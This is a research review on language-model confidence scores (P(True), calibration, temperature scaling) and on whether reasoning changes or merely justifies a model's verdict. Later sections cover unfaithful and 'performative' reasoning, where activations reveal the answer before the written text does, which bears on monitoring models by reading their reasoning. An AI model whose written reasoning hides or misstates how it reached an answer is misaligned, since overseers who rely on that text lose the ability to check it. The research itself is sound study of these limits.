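The error in the probabilities rose in every case, but by very different amounts. To test whether the chat format was responsible, the researchers also ran the tuned models without a chat template. For the letter scores, tuning alone added an average of 13.1 percentage points to the error, and the template added another 2.7. Tuning and the template also improved accuracy, by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively.

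Phalod's results fit this pattern. Phi-2 was the only one of the five models released without instruction or reasoning training. Its P(True) had a calibration error of at most 0.080 in every test, while the other models' errors were all at least 0.239. The gap is large, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only one model without such training.

### Polarised scores

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) describe polarisation, where some models put nearly all their probability on one answer for almost every question, whether the answer is right or wrong. They compared the probabilities of the letters A to D in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science.

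Many instruction-tuned models gave polarised scores, but Mistral's did not. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral gave polarised scores, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models were calibrated about as well as base models or better. The reasoning models' scores were taken after the written reasoning, and reasoning that names an answer biases the probabilities that follow, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the contrast between developers, but had no access to the training details.

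A model's scores can be polarised even when its calibration error is zero, for example if it gives every answer a score of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time. A histogram of the scores shows the polarisation.

In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues had 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models write 685,000 long answers, mostly to science questions, and then judge them with P(True). Many models gave scores near 1 and hardly used the middle of the scale. The calibration plots showed no meaningful relation between P(True) and correctness. How often a model reached the same answer in ten attempts was a much better guide to correctness.

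This is strong evidence against reading these scores as probabilities, but weaker evidence that they contain no information. A calibration plot groups scores into bins, which hides differences between scores very close to 1. Müller and colleagues argue that such differences are mostly noise once the gaps between logits are very large, but they didn't test this. Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models ranked their trivia answers well when Guo and colleagues compared "True" with "False", so P(True) from tuned models can still be informative. A polarised truth score is worth checking by AUROC, without rounding, before discarding it.

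With the prompt that Müller and colleagues chose, the four letters received an average of 0.99 of the probability in instruction-tuned models, so a low option mass doesn't explain the polarised letter scores. The average was only 0.24 in base models, where renormalising greatly improved the calibration of one Mistral model.

Müller and colleagues don't report the option mass for P(True), so a low mass remains a possible cause. Their prompts placed a long answer before the request for a verdict, and Guo and colleagues found that P(True) prompts can leave the answer words with almost no probability.

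### Where P(True) works and where it fails

Phalod's full results suggest that a model needs some ability to answer the questions before it can judge its own answers:

| Model | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | AUROC, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 0.886 | 52.9% | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.759 | 46.8% | 0.608 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.765 | 43.9% | 0.548 |
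| TinyLlama 1.1B | 27.9% | 0.525 | 26.5% | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 27.8% | 0.463 | 40.1% | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model were hardly more accurate than guessing among four options, and their P(True) was also close to chance. The DeepSeek model could probably have done better, because it is trained to reason before it answers and Phalod's method didn't let it do so in either step. At the scored position, it may have been about to write something other than a verdict. Phalod doesn't report the option mass, which would show whether it was. The verification prompt also ended with a space after "Answer:", the convention that lowered accuracy in *Mind the Gap*.

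Every model except DeepSeek's ranked its answers less well on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text is likely to give the false answer and then accept it when asked to check. Phalod gives a similar explanation but cautions that the two tests differ in several ways. The score also depended more on the prompt's wording on TruthfulQA. Changing the opening sentence raised the AUROC of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620.

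The extra prompt that P(True) requires doesn't always give a better confidence score. For Qwen 2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, a confidence based on the summed log-probability of each option's text had an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.667 for P(True). On ARC-Challenge, P(True) scored higher, at 0.886 compared with 0.753 for the option text.

P(True) also does poorly on questions that require calculation. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) tested it on questions about tables, many of which involve counting or adding up rows. On 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.507 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.568 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.608 for GPT-4o-mini. On TableBench, a harder set, results for five models ranged from 0.423 for Gemini to 0.768 for GPT-4o, so P(True) wasn't always close to chance.

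A model may not be able to redo a sum over many rows in a single forward pass, which would explain why checking such an answer is hard. But Voss describes the score only as the model's self-assessed probability after it is asked "Is your answer correct?" and doesn't say whether it came from token probabilities. If the models wrote down a number instead, these results are about confidence written in the generated text.

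P(True) also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense placed the same answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked the model whether it was correct. Across the six open models, P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and the calibration error was 0.098 higher. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 7.6 points and 0.077.

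Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a verdict. This requires no extra computation and reduced the average calibration error in all six models, although the change was negligible for Qwen3 4B. The main test probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, because it presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including those the model wouldn't have chosen. On a version of MMLU without listed options, the average gap was 7.5 points.

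### Temperature scaling

If a model's scores are too extreme but in roughly the right order, a single number can repair much of the damage. Temperature scaling divides the truth score *s* by a temperature τ and converts the result back into a probability:

$$p_\tau = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s/\tau}}$$

One chooses τ on statements with known answers, usually by minimising the log penalty used in pretraining, and then applies it to new statements. Suppose statements with a score of 0.99 are true only 80% of the time. Dividing by a τ of 3.3 reduces their truth score from 4.6 to 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80. The same τ reduces a score of 0.90 to 0.66. This works well if training has stretched all the truth scores by a similar factor.

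Temperature scaling divides every truth score by the same positive number, which doesn't change the scores' order or signs. The AUROC therefore stays the same, no probability crosses 0.5, and a bias towards yes remains. Platt scaling, which multiplies the truth score by one fitted number and adds another, can also correct the bias, but it too preserves the order as long as the multiplier is positive.

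With more than two options, temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly if the score is the probability of the top option. Suppose a model gives its top option 0.87 on one question and splits the rest equally among three others. On a second question, it gives two options 0.73 and 0.27 and the others almost nothing. At τ = 2, the top probabilities become 0.60 and 0.62, which reverses the order. In Phalod's multiple-choice data, temperature scaling changed the AUROC by up to 0.025.

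Voss's results show how little a repaired calibration error can mean. They concern confidence that Llama 3.3 70B stated in words, but the arithmetic is the same for truth scores:

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.518 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.148 | 0.238 | 0.518 |
| Platt scaling | 0.029 | 0.216 | 0.518 |

Platt scaling almost eliminated the calibration error, but the score still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model answered about 69% of the questions correctly, and giving every answer a probability of 0.69 would produce a Brier score of about 0.214, slightly better than that of the corrected score. The ranking improved only when Voss added new information, such as table size and question complexity, which raised the AUROC to 0.619.

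## How a score taken before reasoning relates to the answer given after it

Recalibration rescales a score that the model has already produced, whereas reasoning before answering produces a new score, which can favour the opposite verdict. A model that gives "True" a probability of 0.70 when it must answer at once may give "False" a probability of 0.99 after half a page of reasoning. These are probabilities of different events, so the second is not a more careful measurement of the same opinion. Neither is the chance that the model will answer "true" if someone runs it again.

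### Three quantities

Let *x* be the question and *r* one reasoning text, and let *p*(True) be the renormalised score, so that "True" and "False" add up to 1. The three quantities are

$$\text{direct score} = p(\text{True} \mid x)$$

$$\text{score after one reasoning text} = p(\text{True} \mid x, r)$$

$$\text{average over reasoning texts} = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{True} \mid x, r)$$

The direct score comes from one forward pass with no reasoning in the context, for instance after the empty reasoning block that Qwen3's chat template can insert. For the second score, the model writes out its reasoning, and the user reads the probabilities of the answer words at the end of that text. Averaging the probability of "True" over all possible reasoning texts, weighted by how often the model writes each one, gives the chance that a new run, reasoning included, ends in "True" when sampling at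 temperature 1.

Notation can blur these differences. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) write the average over reasoning paths as the probability of the answer given the instructions. That expression includes no reasoning text, so it looks identical to the direct score. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), by contrast, separates uncertainty about the answer before the model has taken any reasoning path from uncertainty given one particular path.

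A score taken before reasoning need not equal the probability that the model answers "True" after reasoning. By the law of total probability, the probability after reasoning is the average chance of "True" over all possible reasoning texts, each weighted by its probability. The direct score comes from a different procedure, in which the model gives its verdict immediately after an empty reasoning block. The network computes a separate distribution for each context, and ordinary training includes no check that the distribution after an empty block matches the average over everything the model could have written there.

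A score taken before reasoning can differ widely from the answer given after it, as with the claim "391 is a prime number". With no room to try divisors, a model may give "True" the higher probability because 391 looks like a prime. With reasoning, it can find that 17 × 23 = 391, and nearly every run then ends in "False". The direct score would equal the average answer across these runs only if the model could predict the result of the calculation before doing it.

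Runs can also disagree with each other. Suppose the direct score is 0.70, and that 40% of reasoning texts end with a *p*(True) of 0.99 and 60% with 0.01. The average is

$$0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.402$$

The direct verdict, taken before any reasoning, is "true", but most runs that reason first end in "false". Someone who runs the model once sees a nearly certain score, either 0.99 or 0.01, and can't tell from it that the next run may well reverse the verdict.

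If "True" counts as 1 and "False" as 0, the variance of the final verdict is 0.402 × 0.598 = 0.240. Only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.010 of this arises at the last token. The other 96% comes from variation in the reasoning text, which the last token's probability doesn't measure. Repeating the run would usually reveal this variation, since five runs in this example would all give the same verdict only about 9% of the time.

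The averaging has to use probabilities rather than truth scores. The truth scores after reasoning are 4.6 and −4.6, and their weighted mean of −0.92 corresponds to a probability of 0.29 instead of the correct 0.40.

### Why the score saturates after reasoning

A score taken after reasoning tends to saturate, meaning it is very close to 0 or 1. Ordinary next-token prediction can explain this. If a text reads "so the claim must be false" and then "Answer:", the obvious next word is "False", however weak the reasoning was. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. The answer token's probability increasingly measures consistency with the reasoning text and is a weaker indicator of whether the answer is correct.

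They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. To measure how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, they used a ratio that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems:

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement among ten runs |
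|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, no reasoning | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Instruction-tuned, reasoning requested | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

As accuracy rose, the answer probability became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, while agreement between runs became much more useful. But when the instruction-tuned model identified pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, the ranking score fell from 0.525 to 0.264 for agreement and from 0.710 to 0.231 for answer probability.

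Confidence rose for correct and incorrect answers alike. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the rise. Confidence was higher when the reasoning mentioned the eventual answer more often, even among wrong answers. To test this link, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions where the reasoning named the answer, replaced every mention with a mask marker, and scored the same answer again. The ranking improved from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model reached without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens only raised it to 0.210.

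This is good evidence that naming the answer inflates the score, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer was fixed before it began to reason. The results were harder to interpret on MathVista, where masking random tokens made the ranking substantially worse, perhaps because it damaged the steps of the solution.

Text-only models show the same saturation. Li and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set. They compared the answer's probability after one reasoning text with an average over five runs. They also tried a shortcut of their own, which approximates the average from one run by varying a few influential tokens in the reasoning:

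| Confidence score | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K | Calibration error, MATH | AUROC, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one reasoning text | 0.484 | 0.607 | 0.437 | 0.739 |
| Shortcut from one run | 0.336 | 0.613 | 0.258 | 0.695 |
| Average over five runs | 0.289 | 0.664 | 0.158 | 0.795 |

The researchers selected items so that half the answers were wrong. On such a set, a model that gives every answer a probability of 1 has a calibration error of 0.5, so an error of 0.484 means the models were almost completely certain of nearly every answer. The AUROC of 0.739 on MATH shows that small differences near 1 still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. The shortcut made the probabilities much better calibrated but hardly changed the ranking on GSM8K and worsened it on MATH.

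Selecting a sample in which half the answers are wrong also makes the errors look larger than they would for a model that is usually right. This may help explain why Müller and colleagues found some reasoning models had well-calibrated scores after their reasoning.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that prompting models to reason step by step made hallucinations less frequent but weakened many of the signals that detection methods use.

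Reasoning can sway a judge model's verdict even when another model wrote it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), models judged Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions without reasoning first. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. As a judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning that came with them. In one example, the reasoning placed a Green Day song on the wrong album and then gave a coherent account that misidentified the woman in its video.

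Stronger judges could use the same reasoning as evidence. Seeing it lowered the share of answers Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from 43.0% to 18.8% and raised its agreement with the correct labels from 75.8% to 84.0%, although it also rejected more correct answers. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

The style of the reasoning also mattered. When Tu and colleagues added true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, to the start of each reasoning text, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, although the answers hadn't changed. Adding such statements to the end lowered it only to 86.0%. These rates are based on written verdicts, so they don't measure how far the probabilities moved, but they show that a verdict can depend strongly on the reasoning text before it.

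### What reasoning does to a judge's ratings

Saturation discards information even when a model rates on a scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models rate chatbot replies from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. They checked whether the reply people preferred got the higher rating.

They read each rating in two ways. One was the most probable number, which is also what the model writes under greedy decoding. The other was the mean, with each number weighted by its probability. On a scale with only two values, 1 for true and 0 for false, the mean is the renormalised score. The study therefore offers a rare direct comparison between reading the text and reading the probabilities, with and without reasoning. These are the accuracies, in percent, on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies:

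| Judge | Written rating, with reasoning | Written rating, no reasoning | Mean rating, with reasoning | Mean rating, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the reasoning raised the mean rating's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, but the written rating's accuracy by only 1.4. This is probably because reasoning narrowed the distribution from which the mean is calculated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. For Llama, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060.

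Written ratings can hide a judge's preference when two replies tie. If the most probable rating is 7 for both, the probability-weighted mean ratings might still be 7.3 and 6.8. Without reasoning, Llama's written ratings tied in 35% of comparisons, and in those cases the mean ratings were still 69% accurate. After reasoning, nearly all the probability is on one number, so the mean adds little.

Small models were an exception when they saw both replies and had to name the better one. Without reasoning, the accuracy of probability-based choices on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6% for Llama and from 69.7% to 48.8% for Prometheus, but rose from 88.6% to 90.5% for GPT-4o. This task has only two possible answers, so in that respect it is more like a true-or-false question than the rating tasks are. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two replies demands more of a model, and that for a small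 model the benefit of reasoning can outweigh the information lost from the distribution.

The study compares the direct score with the score after only one explanation, which each judge generated with greedy decoding. Averaging over several explanations might restore some of the lost spread, but the researchers didn't test this. They measured agreement with human preferences, which often have no single right answer, so the gain from dropping the reasoning may not carry over to factual claims.

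### When reasoning makes the verdict more accurate

For factual claims, the effect of reasoning depends on whether the model can recall the answer in one step or has to work it out. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared direct answers with reasoned ones for 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning helped mainly with maths and logic. On MMLU, the two kinds of answers were almost equally accurate unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign, which indicates a calculation. Many people concluded that reasoning adds little when a question only requires knowledge.

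Results from 2026 change that picture for hard-to-recall facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and asked them mostly simple questions, such as the year in which someone entered a hall of fame. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate on both sets of questions, and so did a meaningless filler text of the same length, which repeated "Let me think.":

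| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The filler helped even though it contains no facts, and a much shorter filler helped less, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for further computation. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

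The content of the reasoning also helped, especially when measured by whether any of up to 100 attempts was correct. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when given facts about the earlier kings from its own reasoning, with the answer removed.

Facts that a model recalls while reasoning can also be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning texts for the same question. An invented fact can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion, and the saturated score then makes that conclusion look nearly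 certain.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of reasoning by separating what a model has stored from what it can recall. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the text that preceded it in the source. It counted as known only if the model usually gave correct answers to four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

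GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of those that didn't seem to be stored. The facts required no chain of deductions, so the benefit probably came mostly from better recall.

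Extra prompting helps less with a model that already reasons. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an instruction to think step by step improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions.

All three of these studies required the model to produce the answer. A true-or-false question already contains it, so the model only has to recognise it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When the questions offered four options, however, reverse questions were no harder than those in the original direction for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. A model might fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but still recognise "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk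 club" as true. The benefit of reasoning may therefore be smaller for true-or-false verdicts than for open questions, although this study didn't test such verdicts directly.

### Direct and reasoned verdicts on the same claims

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, did test true-or-false verdicts. In May 2025 they gave six models 400 questions from SimpleQA, each with a proposed answer that was wrong half the time. A short prompt asked for a verdict, a longer one set out eight steps of analysis, and the longest added worked examples. The scores are macro F1, which averages performance on the true and the false items and is 1 for a perfect judge:

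| Model | Short prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Steps and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.661 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.595 | 0.550 | 0.523 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.643 | 0.663 | 0.648 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.578 | 0.559 | 0.552 |
| GPT-4o | 0.620 | 0.614 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.587 | 0.528 | 0.572 |

The short prompt did best for four of the six models. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so many of the differences could be due to chance. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the short prompt did best for five of the six, which is surprising because many of those questions require calculation.

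The prompts didn't reliably control whether the models reasoned. Under the short prompt, the models had to "conclude" with a line containing the verdict, so they were free to write an analysis first. On GPQA, Llama 4 Maverick used about 2,900 tokens per item with this prompt, compared with about 550 for GPT-4o, so it probably wrote long analyses. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o seems to have written only the verdict with all three prompts. Its average token counts differ between prompts, but the published spread around each average is exactly the same, as one would expect if only the prompts differed in length.

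Allen and colleagues therefore found that longer instructions didn't help these models, which are now old, to judge factual claims, but this doesn't show that reasoning makes no difference. A proper test would compare a model's verdicts from direct scores, taken after an empty reasoning block, with the same model's verdicts after reasoning about the same claims.

### Which reading suits which claim

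The score taken before reasoning is a sensible first choice for a claim the model can recognise in one step, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", because no reasoning text has yet pushed the score towards 0 or 1. It still needs to be checked for calibration and bias towards "yes", using claims with known answers.

For a claim that has to be worked out, such as the one about 391, the verdict the model writes after reasoning is the better one to use. A score taken before reasoning may reflect little more than how closely the claim resembles typical true claims of its kind. Agreement between several runs is a better measure of confidence than the probability of the last token, which mostly shows that the verdict matches the reasoning before it.

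Reasoning may help the model recall obscure facts, but it also gives the model a chance to invent supporting details. If the score taken before reasoning often disagrees with the answer given after it on claims about such facts, checking both against a sample of these claims with known answers can show which is more accurate.

The purpose of the measurement can matter more than these considerations. If a chatbot always reasons before it replies, the share of its users who read "true" depends on the average over reasoning texts, even for a claim as simple as the one about Riga. In the earlier example, about 40% of users would read "true", even though the direct score was 0.70.

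## Whether the verdict is settled before the reasoning is written

A model often gives the same verdict whether it answers immediately or reasons first. It may have used the reasoning only to justify an answer it would have given anyway, or it may have checked that answer and found no errors. The log-probabilities of the answer words before and after the reasoning can be the same in both cases, so researchers also measure them partway through.

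### Forcing an answer partway through

The forced-answer method, also called early answering, starts from a complete reasoning text. The researcher cuts the text after the first step, then after the second and so on. Each time, the researcher appends an answer stem such as "The statement is" and reads the probabilities of the answer words. With a reasoning model, the marker that ends the reasoning goes before the stem. If *a* is the verdict the model finally gave to question *x*, its probability after the first *i* reasoning steps is

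$$c_i = p(a \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_i)$$

The curve runs from $c_0$, the probability of that verdict with no reasoning, to $c_n$, its probability after the full text. *LIFT* (2025) measures how much the steps removed by a cut at step $i$ mattered as the difference in log-probability, ln $c_n$ − ln $c_i$. If the verdict has a probability of 0.50 after the cut and 0.99 after the full text, the difference is 0.68.

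Three invented curves show typical shapes for a claim that the model ends up calling false:

| Reasoning kept | Flat | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| One third | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Two thirds | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| All | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A flat curve suggests that the verdict was available from the start. A gradual change suggests that several considerations added up, and a sudden change suggests that a single step, such as finding that 391 is 17 × 23, decided the verdict.

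Part of any rise comes from how researchers draw the curve. They plot the probability of whichever verdict the model finally reached, which would tend to rise even if the probabilities changed at random. Plotting the probability of "True" for every item, whatever the final verdict, avoids this.

### How often the verdict changes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made the method well known. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests, and sampled 100 reasoning texts per question, with an average of four sentences each. They then measured how often a shortened text led to a different answer from the full one, averaged over the cutting points. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. Results for five of the tests were:

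| Test | Different answer after a cut | Different answer after a mistake | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the direct answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on the three science tests. On LogiQA, it changed many answers without making them noticeably more accurate.

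On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than it changed the largest model's. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning, meaning that it less accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) disputes this. A weak model that always prefers the same option will also give the same answer with and without reasoning. After correcting for such preferences, the study found that apparent unfaithfulness rose almost in line with accuracy. The measure may therefore mostly show whether a model can do the task without reasoning.

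How often reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on how the model was trained. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on commonsense, law-exam and science questions in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. Reasoning changed the initial answer in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models, 24% for reasoning models and 65% for distilled models, which were trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning texts.

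Instruction-tuned models mostly had flat curves, except on hard science questions. The distilled models' curves often rose sharply at the very end. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B often had flat curves, while QwQ-32B's curves moved more, even when its answer stayed the same.

These averages combine tasks on which reasoning had very different effects. Reasoning left Qwen3-32B's accuracy on commonsense questions almost unchanged (85% and 84%) but raised it from 32% to 89% on logic puzzles from a law school admission test. It must therefore have changed at least 57% of the model's answers to the puzzles.

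Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence. The table gives the percentage of items on which the answer never changed from the first reading to the last:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS 20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 67.9 | 56.1 |
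| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19.4 | 31.2 | 9.9 |

The study's title describes tool choice much better than maths. Many of the changes in answer were also brief. Qwen3-4B switched answers an average of 3.6 times per multiple-choice question, but only 0.6 times when Datta and colleagues ignored answers that didn't last for several sentences. A single forced answer near a switch can therefore be misleading.

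### Predicting the verdict from activations

A second approach is to look for the final answer in the model's internal activations before the model has written any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this for yes-or-no judgements. Five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed, whether an action was socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

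The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning. They computed one average for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and another for those it answered "no", and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed in that direction.

In a separate test, they took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

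| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | AUROC for the final answer | Changed when reasoning removed | Changed when reasoning falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% and 80% | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 86% and 86% | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 72% and 82% | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logic | 69% and 78% | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

The final answer was almost perfectly predictable on tasks where reasoning added little accuracy, and much less predictable on logic questions. Removing the reasoning rarely changed the answer on logic questions, which seems to contradict this, but that test used only questions the model had answered correctly, which probably included many easy ones.

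Cox and colleagues then added the direction to the activations while the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. Some models invented a premise to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct premises but drew the opposite conclusion.

This shows that the direction affects the answer, but the intervention continued while the model wrote its answer, so the effect may partly come from pushing the model towards "yes" or "no" at that point. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the final answer was harder to predict on every task except anachronisms, and adding the direction had a negligible effect.

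In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways to predict the final answer from part of the reasoning: applying a probe to the activations, forcing the model to answer at that point, and having another language model read the text so far and report whether the text pointed to an answer yet.

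On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, while the text reader caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

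They call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing although its activations already indicate a confident answer. In one example, the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% from the first step of a question about the term "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times.

The gap shows that the text reveals the answer late, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. It doesn't show that the text is useless, because a model that really examined four options before choosing one would produce a similar gap if its first guess was usually right.

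### Justification or checking

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. Information can pass through the written reasoning or go directly to the answer. Either route can produce plausible reasoning that agrees with the answer. On the sceptical reading, an early score that matches the final answer shows that the model took the direct route and wrote the reasoning as a justification.

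An early verdict may also match the final one because the question is easy. A check that finds no error leaves the verdict unchanged, but the same check might have changed a wrong verdict. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes too.

Cox and colleagues' anachronism results count against the strict sceptical reading, that the verdict is settled before the reasoning is written. The models could usually answer without their reasoning, but false reasoning still reversed 68% of their correct answers, so their early verdicts were not fixed. For judgements of social acceptability the figure was 18%, which fits the sceptical reading better.

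Still, a model that follows planted reasoning may only be continuing the text consistently, the same tendency that pushes scores towards 0 or 1 after reasoning. Corrections in the model's own reasoning are better evidence that the reasoning is useful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that reasoning models changed their answers about as rarely as instruction-tuned ones, but a larger share of the reasoning models' texts corrected a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), reasoning models' confidence estimates became more accurate as the reasoning went on, but other models' estimates did not.

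Words such as "wait" are weaker evidence. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations about twice as often in texts where the probe was not confident throughout as in texts where it was (0.045 per step, compared with 0.020). But these moments didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

Editing the reasoning at different points can show which part matters. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In GPT-OSS 20B, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This rise came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning, depending on the test, and after only 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model.

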